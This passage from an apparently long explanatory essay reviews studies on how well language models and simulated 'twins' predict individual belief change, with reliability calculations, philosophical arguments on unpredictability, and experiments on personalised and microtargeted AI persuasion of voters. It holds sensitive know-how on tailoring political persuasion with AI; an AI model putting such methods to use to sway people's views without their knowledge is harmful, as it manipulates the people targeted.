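A report that a simulated person "was persuaded" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher phrased the instruction. A campaigner could conclude that nearly any argument will work on the nurse after asking Gemini to *be* her, but that hardly any will after asking it to *predict* her reaction.

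### Problems with the Reddit labels

The people in this test had asked strangers to change their minds, so the results may not apply to the majority of people who hear a political argument without asking for one.

A missing delta is also weak evidence that an argument failed. The poster may never have read the reply, or may have already changed their mind because of another one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some replies started a discussion that later persuaded the poster, and these could still count as failures. A delta can mark a small concession or a complete reversal, but the models' instructions asked for at least a "substantial adjustment", so a model could correctly judge that a reply had led to only a small concession and be marked wrong.

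These problems lower the score a perfect judge could reach, but probably not to near 59%. Suppose posters never read half of the unsuccessful replies, and half of those would have persuaded them. A judge who always knew which replies were persuasive would be right about every successful reply and three quarters of the unsuccessful ones, or 87.5% overall.

A more important limitation is that the models had only one post from each poster, with no information about the poster's age, political history or past reactions. Both replies in a pair went to the same poster, so the test could not measure whether a model knew who is easy to persuade. It measured only how well a model judged which arguments work, and a high score would not have shown whether the model was good at judging what works on everyone or what works on that particular person. Chen and colleagues also did not give the task to human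 judges, so it is unclear whether people would do better than 59%.

### Reactions to other people's beliefs

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave the models a little more information about each person. They used data from an earlier three-round experiment in which participants rated, from 0 to 4, how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel. Participants then saw other people's ratings and reasons, could revise their own rating, and chose whose opinions to see in later rounds. The researchers built twins of 341 participants from their demographics and a short personality test, and ran them on 12 open models, the largest being gpt-oss-120b.

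The correlation between the twins' and participants' first ratings was at most 0.31. Proma and colleagues describe the correlation between the twins' and participants' belief changes as weak for every model, and larger models were not consistently better than small ones. The twins also generally changed their ratings more than the participants did.

The researchers measured conformity by correlating how far a person moved their rating with the gap between their first rating and the average rating they were shown. The correlation was about 0.32 for the participants. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, mostly between 0.38 and 0.55, and for eight of them the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Because the first rating is part of both quantities, random fluctuation alone would produce some positive correlation, but this applies to both people and models.

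The correlation for belief change was weak partly because each twin started from its own first rating instead of the participant's. Suppose the nurse rates a statement at 3 and sees that others average 2. If she conforms, she moves down. A twin that follows the same rule but wrongly starts at 1 moves up, so it gets the direction wrong. Pohl and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their models each participant's real first rating, but the models still could not predict which comments a participant would find convincing.

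Two other choices probably lowered the scores. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers more random, which helps to reproduce the variety in a group but adds error to each individual prediction. They also simulated each round separately, so a twin in round three had no record of the first two rounds, which the participant would have remembered. The result shows that a short profile and an open model are not enough to predict who will change their rating. Proma and colleagues point out that a detailed record and a stronger model might do better.

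The twins were much better at choosing whom to follow. The average rating of the people a twin chose correlated highly with the average for the people its participant chose. However, most models chose people whose ratings were further from their own than participants did. Part of the twins' success may come from picking from the same limited list as their participants.

### Chatbot conversations about the environment

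In the studies above, people read what others had written. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested conversations of up to five rounds with a chatbot that argued for greener behaviour. About 1,200 American adults talked to a standard chatbot, talked to one that first asked about their lives, or read a fixed text. The researchers then repeated the procedure with two kinds of artificial participant: simulated ones, which had the traits of the real participants, and synthetic ones, which had invented traits.

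The real participants barely changed, and the artificial ones changed a lot. The table shows the average changes, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated from real people | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy (standard chatbot) | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| Intention to act | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.187 |
| Sustainable consumption | 0.017 | 0.139 | 0.246 |

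Basing the simulated participants on real people's traits reduced the exaggeration, but their intention to act still rose about 15 times as much as that of the real participants.

One question asked how much single-use plastic participants already used. A short conversation cannot change that, and the real participants gave almost exactly the same answer before and after. The simulated participants changed their answers by 0.21 and the synthetic ones by 0.17, which Doudkin and colleagues interpret as a bias towards socially desirable answers. The same bias could have affected the other questions, so the changes there are hard to trust too.

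Before the main experiment, the researchers also used artificial participants to choose the arguments. They ran 15,000 simulated interactions with seven ways of persuading people and kept the four that seemed to work best. With real people, hardly any of the four made a measurable difference. The main exception was asking people to imagine their future selves, which slightly raised their intention to act when the personalised chatbot did it. With so many outcomes and strategies tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

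For some outcomes, the strategies that moved synthetic participants most moved real people least. The correlation between the two sets of effects was -0.97 for reported plastic use, but it is based on only four strategies, and real people's answers differed so little between strategies that ranking them is almost meaningless.

All of these comparisons are between group averages. Every simulated participant had a real counterpart, so the researchers could have checked whether the people whose views changed most were the ones whose simulations changed most, but they do not report this. Every group also received a persuasive message, including the group given the fixed text, so the experiment cannot show what effect any message had compared with no message.

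### Twins that argue against their own opinion

The most detailed records come from the Columbia mega-study, whose attitude-change study was about a universal basic income. Peng and colleagues asked 1,001 people to rate their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. They then asked each person to consider the opposite view, write one argument for it that they personally found compelling, and rate the policy again. The nurse, who starts at 40, would have had to write an argument in favour.

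People moved 6.17 points towards the other side on average, but their twins moved only 2.80 points. The researchers had thought the twins might give up their opinions too readily, because developers train language models to follow instructions.

People and twins differed even more in how widely individual changes varied, with a standard deviation of 14.80 points for people and 2.43 for twins. Some people must have moved a long way while many others moved little or in the opposite direction, but nearly all the twins shifted by a few points.

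The relation between extreme opinions and change was also reversed in the twins. People at either end of the scale moved about 2 points less than people at 50, whereas twins with extreme opinions moved about 3 points more than neutral twins. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins may lack something like the certainty that makes people with extreme views harder to move. They also note that the twins' pattern looks like regression to the mean, where extreme values tend to be followed by more moderate ones.

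The twins' arguments reflected little about the individuals they were modelled on. On a measure of similarity in wording and meaning, a person's argument scored 0.19 with their own twin's argument and 0.18 with a randomly chosen twin's. This difference is tiny, though statistically reliable with a thousand pairs.

The comparison has some flaws. For technical reasons, the survey told people which side to argue for, while the twins were told only to take a different position from their own. This could explain part of the difference in average change. No group rated the policy twice without writing anything, so some of the people's 6-point change may be ordinary inconsistency. The scoring adds to this problem because it counted any change by someone who started out neutral as a move towards the other side. Writing an argument also differs from hearing one from a campaigner.

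Language models can overestimate or underestimate persuasion. The artificial participants in the environmental conversations changed their views too much, these twins changed theirs too little, and Gemini could err either way depending on the instruction. A campaigner therefore can't correct the predictions by a fixed factor. He would need a pilot study with real people for each new set-up, and even that would correct only the average, not the predictions of who will change their views.

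As with opinions, even ideal predictions would vary less than the real outcomes, so the twins' small spread does not by itself mean that they failed to identify those people. The spread of ideal predictions would equal the spread of the real outcomes multiplied by the correlation between the two. The twins' changes varied about a sixth as much as people's (2.43 / 14.80 = 0.16), which would be appropriate if they correlated at 0.16 with the real changes. That is close to the average correlation of about 0.2 that these twins reached across all the mega-study's questions. The account of this experiment does not give the actual correlation, but anyone can calculate it from the people's and twins' answers, which Peng and colleagues have published.

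## How accurate such predictions could become

Some causes of these weak results are temporary. The models often had little information about the people, and hardly any had records of how those people had reacted to earlier arguments. Other limits would remain even if the campaigner had a far better record of the nurse and a far better model.

### Do survey answers record real opinions?

If the nurse rates a basic income at 40 today and at 47 in two weeks, she may have changed her mind, or she may hold the same opinion and have marked the scale differently. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in 1964, using interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them switched sides between interviews. If they had been slowly changing their minds, one would expect answers four years apart to agree less than answers two years apart,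 but on a question about the government's role in housing and electricity, they agreed about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on such questions and that the rest answered more or less at random.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that the same pattern would appear if people had stable opinions and the questions measured them badly. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) supported him by averaging people's answers to many questions about the same broad area, such as the government's involvement in the economy. Random errors partly cancel in an average, and the averages were much more stable than single answers.

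A stable average does not prove that each opinion in it is stable, though. The nurse could consistently favor public spending but have no settled view of a basic income. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) found that people have stable views mainly when they know which party holds which positions and agree with their own party. They concluded that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many issues. By contrast, *Static stability and evolving constraint* corrected for measurement error in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and found surprisingly stable preferences, including among people with little political sophistication.

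Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) measured how much of the variation in people's answers comes from instability, without determining what causes it. On prominent American issues, they attributed about one seventh of the variation to general left-right ideology, three sevenths to stable views that ideology does not predict, and three sevenths to instability.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the questions measure the nurse's opinion poorly, the campaigner can ask more of them. If her opinion really does fluctuate, a longer questionnaire will only record more precisely an opinion that may be different next week, so he would have to question her shortly before making his argument.

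### Why change is harder to measure than opinion

A measured belief change is the difference between two ratings, so it contains the errors of both, while most of the person's stable opinion cancels out.

Suppose ratings before and after an argument vary equally across people, with variance V. Each has reliability R, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between people. The correlation between the two ratings is r. Then:

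- variance of measured change = V + V − 2rV = 2V(1 − r)
- variance due to error = 2V(1 − R), because each rating contributes V(1 − R)
- variance of true change = 2V(1 − r) − 2V(1 − R) = 2V(R − r)

Dividing the variance of true change by the variance of measured change gives

reliability of change = (R − r) / (1 − r)

For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between people's answers two weeks apart, a reasonable stand-in for R. If r is 0.70, the reliability of change is 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.20, so four fifths of the apparent differences in how much people changed would be error.

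No predictor can correlate with such a measurement more highly than the square root of the measurement's reliability, a limit called the reliability ceiling. Predictions that matched everyone's true change exactly would therefore correlate at only about 0.45 with the measured change. If R were 0.90 and r were still 0.70, the reliability would be 0.67 and the ceiling about 0.82.

For the same people, better questions that raised R from 0.76 to 0.90 would raise the ceiling from 0.45 to about 0.64, not 0.82, because reducing the error in both ratings would also raise r. When R is 0.76, the correlation between people's *true* opinions before and after is 0.70 / 0.76, or 0.92. With R at 0.90, r would therefore be about 0.83. At that reliability, the ceiling would reach 0.82 only if people differed more in how much their opinions truly changed.

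The next table shows what happens if the researcher instead averages the answers to several equally good questions about the same opinion. It uses the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of an average.

| Questions averaged, before and after | Reliability of each rating | Correlation before to after | Reliability of change | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
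| 4 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Measurement error limits accuracy, but spending more on measurement can reduce it, at least if the instability in people's answers comes from the questions. One practical obstacle is that few people want to answer ten questions about a basic income twice.

The derivation assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated to each other and to the true opinions. This is doubtful when both ratings come from one session. If the nurse remembers that she said 40 and adjusts from there, the two ratings share some error, which cancels in the subtraction and makes the change more reliable than the formula implies. The two-week figure also counts real changes of opinion during those weeks as error.

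The ceiling also assumes that the predictor has no information about the errors, but a person's recorded first rating provides some. People who happen to rate too high the first time tend to give a lower rating the second time. With r at 0.70, predicting only that high ratings will fall and low ones will rise gives a correlation of 0.39 with measured change. In theory, a model given people's true opinions as well as their first ratings could reach 0.77. But the campaigner gains nothing from predicting these shifts, because they would happen without any campaigning. A fair test would compare the model with a rule that uses only the first rating.

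A low ceiling can also make a good model look less accurate than it is. If the ceiling is 0.45 and the predictions of a model without access to the first ratings correlate at 0.20 with measured change, their correlation with true change is 0.20 / 0.45, or about 0.44. Park and colleagues make a similar correction for standing opinions, which raises their twins' correlation with people's answers from 0.64 to 0.74.

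### The comparison nobody can observe

Even perfect ratings would not reveal the argument's effect on the nurse, because she cannot both hear it and not hear it, and she can hear it for the first time only once.

Suppose researchers randomly choose who hears an argument, and 50% of those who hear it support a basic income, compared with 40% of those who don't. The argument may have won over 10 people in every 100 and driven nobody away, or it may have won over 50 and driven away 40. A larger experiment would measure the two percentages more precisely, but it would not show which of these happened.

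Medical researchers often use a crossover design, in which each patient takes both treatments in a random order, with a pause in between so that the first can wear off. This works less well with arguments. In experiments that Coppock (2021) describes in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a third to a half of the average effect remained after ten days. Even when the effect has faded, the nurse may remember the argument. Randomising the order lets researchers estimate how much carries over on average, but not how much carried over for her.

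Researchers can learn more by giving the same people many different arguments over several months and randomly including some occasions with no argument. They can then estimate the average effect of each argument and see whether some people are generally easier to persuade. If they use several arguments of each kind, they can also see whether the nurse responds better to practical arguments than to moral ones. They still can't separate her response to a particular argument on a particular day from chance, so any estimate of it has to assume that she responds to it much as she does to similar arguments.

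The study *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* randomly assigns people to small discussion groups. After removing measurement error, it distinguishes a general move to the left or right from a change of mind on one topic. Without random assignment, people who were going to change anyway could look as if the discussion had persuaded them.

The campaigner can test predictions of individual effects without observing the effect on any one person. He uses the model to predict the effect on each person and groups people by the predicted size. Within each group, he randomly chooses who hears the argument. If the model predicts an effect of 8 points for one group and 2 for another, and those predictions are accurate, listeners should end up about 8 points above non-listeners in the first group and about 2 points above them in the second. None of the studies described so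 far reports a test like this for arguments.

Average effects are easier to predict. Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments with their participants and the twins, and the twins' effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the participants'. But five experiments are very few, and the twins' effects were typically 4.9 times too large.

### How much do people differ in their response?

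If an argument moved everyone by 4 points, personal data would add nothing to a prediction of its effect on a particular person. The value of an individual prediction therefore depends on how much an argument's effect really varies from person to person.

Coppock argues that people differ little in how they respond to an argument. In the draft of his 2023 book, he draws on 23 survey experiments with facts and arguments about American policy. The strong form of his hypothesis, that information has the same effect on everyone, is easy to refute, and he accepts that it is not exactly true. The weak form is that an argument does not persuade one group while moving another in the opposite direction, and he found no such backlash in any of the experiments. Typical effects were about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and were similar for men and women, young and old, and Democrats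 and Republicans. This agrees with his dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016). Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) also reports that when ordinary citizens tried to persuade others, far more attempts succeeded than backfired.

One of Coppock's own examples shows how different effects can be and still count as "similar". He and two colleagues had people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, and compared their support for the tax, on a scale from 1 to 7, with that of people who had not read the article. In an online sample of 860, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, the effects were 0.52 and 0.29. Support rose in all four groups, which fits the weak form. But in the online sample the effect was about twice as large among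 Republicans as among Democrats, and chance would not easily explain the difference.

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), John Sides asks whether the parties still move in parallel if one moves two or three times as far as the other. Coppock answers in the book that equal changes in underlying opinion can produce unequal changes on a survey scale. For example, someone who strongly opposes a policy may soften a little and still tick "strongly oppose". This could explain some of the difference, but it is hard to test.

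The hypothesis also covers only facts and arguments, not group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. So if the campaigner tells the nurse which party wants a basic income, her own party is a good guide to which way she will move. Sides and Eunji Kim point out that much of real politics consists of such cues. Jamie Druckman adds that Coppock did not study messages aimed at particular people, or differences in people's ability and motivation to think about an argument.

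I find a different gap more important for predicting individuals.

Two groups can have the same average response even though their members respond very differently. If half of each party moved 8 points and the other half did not move, both parties would average 4 points. Knowing a person's party would not help predict whether they moved, but knowing something else about them might. In the same discussion, Diana Mutz suggests that it could help to know whether the information is new to the person and whether it concerns an aspect of the policy they care about.

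The size of these hidden differences is hard to measure. In the basic income experiment by Peng and colleagues, people's changes had a standard deviation of 14.80 points, but measurement error alone could produce nearly all of that variation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and a reliability of 0.88, error would give the changes a standard deviation of 14.7 points. Comparing people who heard an argument with people who didn't is only slightly more informative. If true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and were unrelated to people's starting opinions, the standard deviation of the listeners' ratings would rise only from 30 to 30.4.

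If an argument affects people in nearly the same way, there is little individual difference to predict. Suppose measured changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and true individual effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. Predictions that matched every true effect exactly would then correlate with the measured changes at 2 / 15, or 0.13. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation could reach 0.53.

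### What the record leaves out

Even a very large record of people's lives sometimes does little to help predict what will happen to them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The data contained 12,942 variables per family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes for when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

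The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, much like those of the language models that judged replies on Reddit.

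To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people whose records are identical. If 100 people had the same record as the nurse and reacted differently to the paperwork argument, the best possible prediction would be their average reaction, and it would be wrong for most of them. Learning error is the gap between that average and the model's prediction.

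The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. A boy the researchers call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but an actual one of 1.75, because for that one term, after data collection had ended, he studied in the basement, where he played video games. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, partly because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school, which no survey had asked about. Another girl, Hennessey, had told a survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, which did not capture the fact that the two physically fought.

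The nurse's record could fail in the same ways. She may have quarrelled with a colleague about benefits yesterday, or have a brother who lives on them, or have ticked "somewhat oppose" because no other option fitted better. Error is irreducible only for a given record, so asking about the brother would remove some of it. But extra detail makes learning harder. Even if the 12,942 variables were all yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived. This may be less of a problem for language models, because they can draw on general knowledge about people as well as on the cases in one dataset.

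The scores from the Challenge don't show how accurately persuasion can be predicted, because six years passed between the last data and the outcomes. A campaigner can question the nurse minutes before making his argument, which leaves much less time for something to happen that would affect the nurse's response.

### Errors over a conversation

Each reply in a conversation depends on what came before. If a model predicts each of a person's replies with 70% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of predicting all four replies in a four-turn conversation correctly. With 90% accuracy per reply, the chance is about 66%.

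Errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model predicts the first two turns correctly, it probably represents the nurse accurately and will do better than 70% on the rest. If it wrongly predicts that she will accept the point about paperwork, it may base its later predictions on a conversation that never takes place.

The 24% is also for a harder task than the campaigner's. He mainly cares about the nurse's final opinion, and many different conversations can lead to the same one. If the model's predictions of how far her opinion moves are typically off by 5 points per turn, the typical error after four turns is 10 points if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and 20 if they all go in the same direction.

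He can also correct the model during the conversation. A chatbot sees the nurse's real reply before it chooses its next argument, so it only has to predict one turn at a time. Accumulating errors, which are a serious obstacle to planning a whole conversation in advance, are therefore a much smaller problem when the chatbot adapts to each reply.

### People who know the prediction

Some philosophers have argued that no amount of data could make people fully predictable, because a person who knows a prediction can defy it. Scriven (1965) gave a formal version of this argument in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. Suppose the nurse must either sign a petition or refuse, and she cares more about surprising the campaigner than about which she does. She also knows all the information he uses to predict her choice and has time to work out what follows from it. She would then work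 out which choice the information implied and make the other one, so the information cannot imply a correct prediction.

Announcing a prediction can make it false, but Scriven claims that a person can also defeat a secret prediction. In his example, the campaigner tells the nurse nothing, but she can work out what he predicted and do the opposite. Reversing the prediction does not help him, because she can work out the reversal too.

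Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that the argument tacitly assumes that the campaigner and the nurse can both finish their calculations. To predict the nurse, the campaigner must calculate what she will calculate, and she must calculate what he will calculate. For any particular nurse, a campaigner with enough computing power could finish, and for any particular campaigner, a nurse with enough computing power could finish too, but it does not follow that both could finish against each other. If she runs out of time, his prediction stands, and if he runs out, he is only guessing. Scriven's argument therefore shows that a given predictor can fail, but not that some person is unpredictable to every predictor.

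The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay made a different argument in 1960. Suppose a scientist could predict the nurse's decision from a complete description of her brain. Believing the prediction would change her brain and make the description out of date, so she would not be mistaken to reject the prediction before she decided. MacKay accepted that an observer who did not tell her the prediction could still be right, so his argument mainly limits what she must believe about herself rather than what others can predict.

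A lamp wired to switch on whenever someone predicts that it will stay dark would make that prediction false, so defying a prediction does not require anything special about human minds. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) argues that the freedom to act against a prediction is compatible with deterministic laws of nature. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers the existing solutions to the paradox inadequate.

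A public prediction can still come true. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if people's behaviour changes smoothly with the published number, at least one number remains correct after publication. Say the nurse's rating will be 60 minus half the number the campaigner predicts. If he predicts 60, she will answer 30, but if he predicts 40, she will answer 40. No such number exists for someone determined to give a different answer from the one predicted.

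In ordinary persuasion, the nurse does not know what data the campaigner has, cannot run his model, and usually cares more about the policy than about surprising him. If she learns that he has profiled her, she may well distrust everything he says, but a model could predict that reaction too.

### Which limits matter now

Predictions of standing opinions have fairly little room to improve, because Park and colleagues' best model was already within about four percentage points of people's own consistency. Predictions on less familiar questions, such as those in the Columbia mega-study, could improve more.

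Predictions of who will respond to an argument are much worse than measurement error alone can explain. A perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.45 even with the noisy single question in the example above, but the models Pohl and colleagues tested could barely predict which comments people would find convincing. The main obstacle now is probably the shortage of data on how the same people respond to many arguments. Without such data, researchers can neither train a model on individual reactions nor find out how much people truly differ.

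Better records and models could improve the predictions considerably if those differences turn out to be large. But if they are as small as Coppock's results suggest, the predictions will soon stop improving, however much data the campaigner collects. The models still have trouble predicting how someone will respond to a single argument, even when that person isn't trying to defy the prediction, so defiance and the accumulation of errors over a series of arguments hardly matter yet.

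## What better prediction would add to persuasion

A campaigner who can't predict how the nurse will react to an argument may still persuade her by using the argument for a basic income that works best on average. Choosing that argument requires no information about her. A model of the nurse is useful to him only if it leads him to a better choice.

### Finding the best argument on average

Experience is a poor guide to which argument will persuade people. In the test by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, professional campaigners did barely better than chance and not meaningfully better than members of the public. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear face masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the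 messages' effects. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that campaign staff judge an advert by how it affects them, although they are often younger and more political than the voters they want to reach.

Testing adverts on people is a better way to find the persuasive ones than relying on theory. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. Some adverts were somewhat more persuasive than others, but common theories of persuasion were little help in predicting which.

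Language models may offer a cheaper test. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans and the messages from each experiment, asked it to answer as those people would, and compared the average answers to different messages. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, at least as high as for human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain the result.

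Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology points out in a commentary that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Training on the task may help too. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments made the models' simulations of other experiments more accurate.

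GPT-4 would probably help the campaigner less than the 0.85 correlation suggests. That figure covers experiments on many subjects, with both large and small effects, while he has to rank several arguments for the same policy. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies, which are closer to his task because they compare many messages or other interventions on the same outcome. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

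Park and colleagues ran a smaller test, repeating five experiments with their twins, including one on how the apparent intent behind an act affects blame. The twins' effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the participants', but this estimate is imprecise because there were only five experiments. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

Detailed records did not improve this correlation. Twins given only a self-written paragraph did about as well as twins given both an interview and survey answers. But the records reduced exaggeration, from 8.2 times the real effect for twins with demographics alone to 4.9 times for twins with both records. In one experiment, the participants showed almost no effect. Twins with demographics alone showed a clear positive effect, and twins with only survey answers showed a clear negative one. Twins with both records correctly showed no clear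 effect.

If a simulation overestimates the effects of all arguments equally, the error doesn't harm a campaigner's choice between them. But it could mislead him about whether to campaign at all, because an argument with a simulated effect of 10 points may have a real effect of two.

### Why averages are easier to predict

Random errors largely cancel in an average. Suppose measured belief changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. If 1,000 people hear an argument and 1,000 do not, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average changes is 15 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.7 points. A researcher can therefore measure an average effect of 4 points fairly well, but could not distinguish the same effect in one person from random variation.

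Coppock found that facts and arguments tend to move different groups by similar amounts. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that facts about Covid vaccines raised the intention to get vaccinated about equally among strong Republicans, strong Democrats and everyone in between. When an argument consists of facts, the average effect is already a reasonable prediction for most people.

### What a personal model could gain

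The campaigner can calculate how much he would gain from a model of each person. Suppose he has k arguments that are equally good on average, though for any one person some work better than others. σ is the standard deviation of these person-by-argument differences, and r is the correlation between the model's predictions of the differences and their true values.

No prediction is perfect, so the campaigner should expect an argument that looks unusually good for the nurse to be less unusual than it looks. If both the predictions and the true differences follow a normal distribution, and a prediction is z standard deviations above average, the best estimate of the true difference is r × σ × z. He picks the argument with the highest z, so on average he gains

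expected gain = r × σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the average of the largest of k independent random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two arguments, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20. The table gives the gain in points on a 100-point scale, compared with using any one of the arguments on everyone.

| Number of arguments | Spread of differences (σ) | Gain at r = 0.2 | Gain at r = 0.6 | Gain at r = 1 |
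|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2 points | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 points | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 5 points | 1.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

With five arguments and a spread of 5 points, perfect prediction would add 5.8 points. A typical argument achieves about that much, so a perfect model could roughly double the campaigner's effect. At r = 0.2, the gain is 1.2 points. The gain is proportional to r, while going from five arguments to 20 raises it by only about 60%.

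A model can predict exactly who is easy to persuade and still have an r of zero in this formula if it can't predict which argument suits whom. The models that Pohl and colleagues tested scored near zero on a similar task. Even an r of 0.2 may therefore be optimistic for now, and nobody knows whether σ is nearer to 2 points or 5.

The gain shrinks further when one argument is better on average, as with the paperwork argument (4 points) and the child poverty argument (2 points) in the first example. The campaigner should then switch to child poverty only for people whose predicted preference for it outweighs the 2-point gap. If d is the gap and s = r × σ × √2 is the standard deviation of the predicted differences between the two arguments, then

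gain over always using the better argument = s × φ(d/s) − d × (1 − Φ(d/s))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the share of the distribution below a given point. With σ at 5 points, the gain is 0.05 points at r = 0.2, 0.9 at r = 0.6 and 1.9 at r = 1. At r = 0.2, a gap of just 2 points removes more than nine tenths of the benefit, because the model is hardly ever confident enough to justify switching.

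### Experiments with personalised messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) came closest to carrying out this calculation with real people, in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. Microtargeting means choosing political messages to suit the individuals or small groups who receive them. They tested a set of messages on one sample, trained a statistical model on the results to choose a message for each person, and tested its choices on new people. When all the messages concerned the same policy, the model's choices were on average an estimated 70% or more persuasive than alternatives such as showing everyone the best single message.

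The 70% advantage of targeting over the best single message is relative to a small effect. If the best single message moved people by 3 points, targeting would add about 2 more. Most of the advantage also came from one of the two policies in the study. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting by one attribute worked just as well as targeting by several. According to MIT Sloan, combining ideology, age and moral values brought no further benefit.

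A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a fixed set. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts compared three kinds of GPT-4 message: messages tailored to people's real attributes, messages tailored to the wrong attributes, and the best message GPT-4 could write for a general audience. The correctly tailored messages were persuasive, but no more so than the general one.

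*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total, one about immigration and the other about political topics in schools. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own view. Some people read a general message, and others read one tailored to their demographics and politics. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued with them or encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. Most versions shifted people's views by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Tailoring made no clear difference, and encouraging people to find their own reasons was often the least effective method.

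The experiments could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so a smaller benefit from tailoring might have gone unnoticed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked about politics with one of 19 language models, a sample large enough to measure much smaller effects. Some of the models received a participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and some were also trained using nine personal facts, such as age and party. The table compares the effect of this personal information with that of other changes.

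| Change to the persuader | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

None of the ways of using personal information added more than one point, and the average was 0.43 points. If the models had been choosing among five equally good arguments, the formula above would give r × σ as 0.43 / 1.16, or 0.37. That fits a spread of 5 points with an r of 0.07, or a spread of 2 points with an r of 0.18. These figures are only illustrative, because the models wrote their own arguments, but either pair would mean that the models made little use of differences between people.

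### Why some studies find larger benefits

In the study most often cited in favour of personalisation, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 was given participants' demographics, the odds that they would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 64%.

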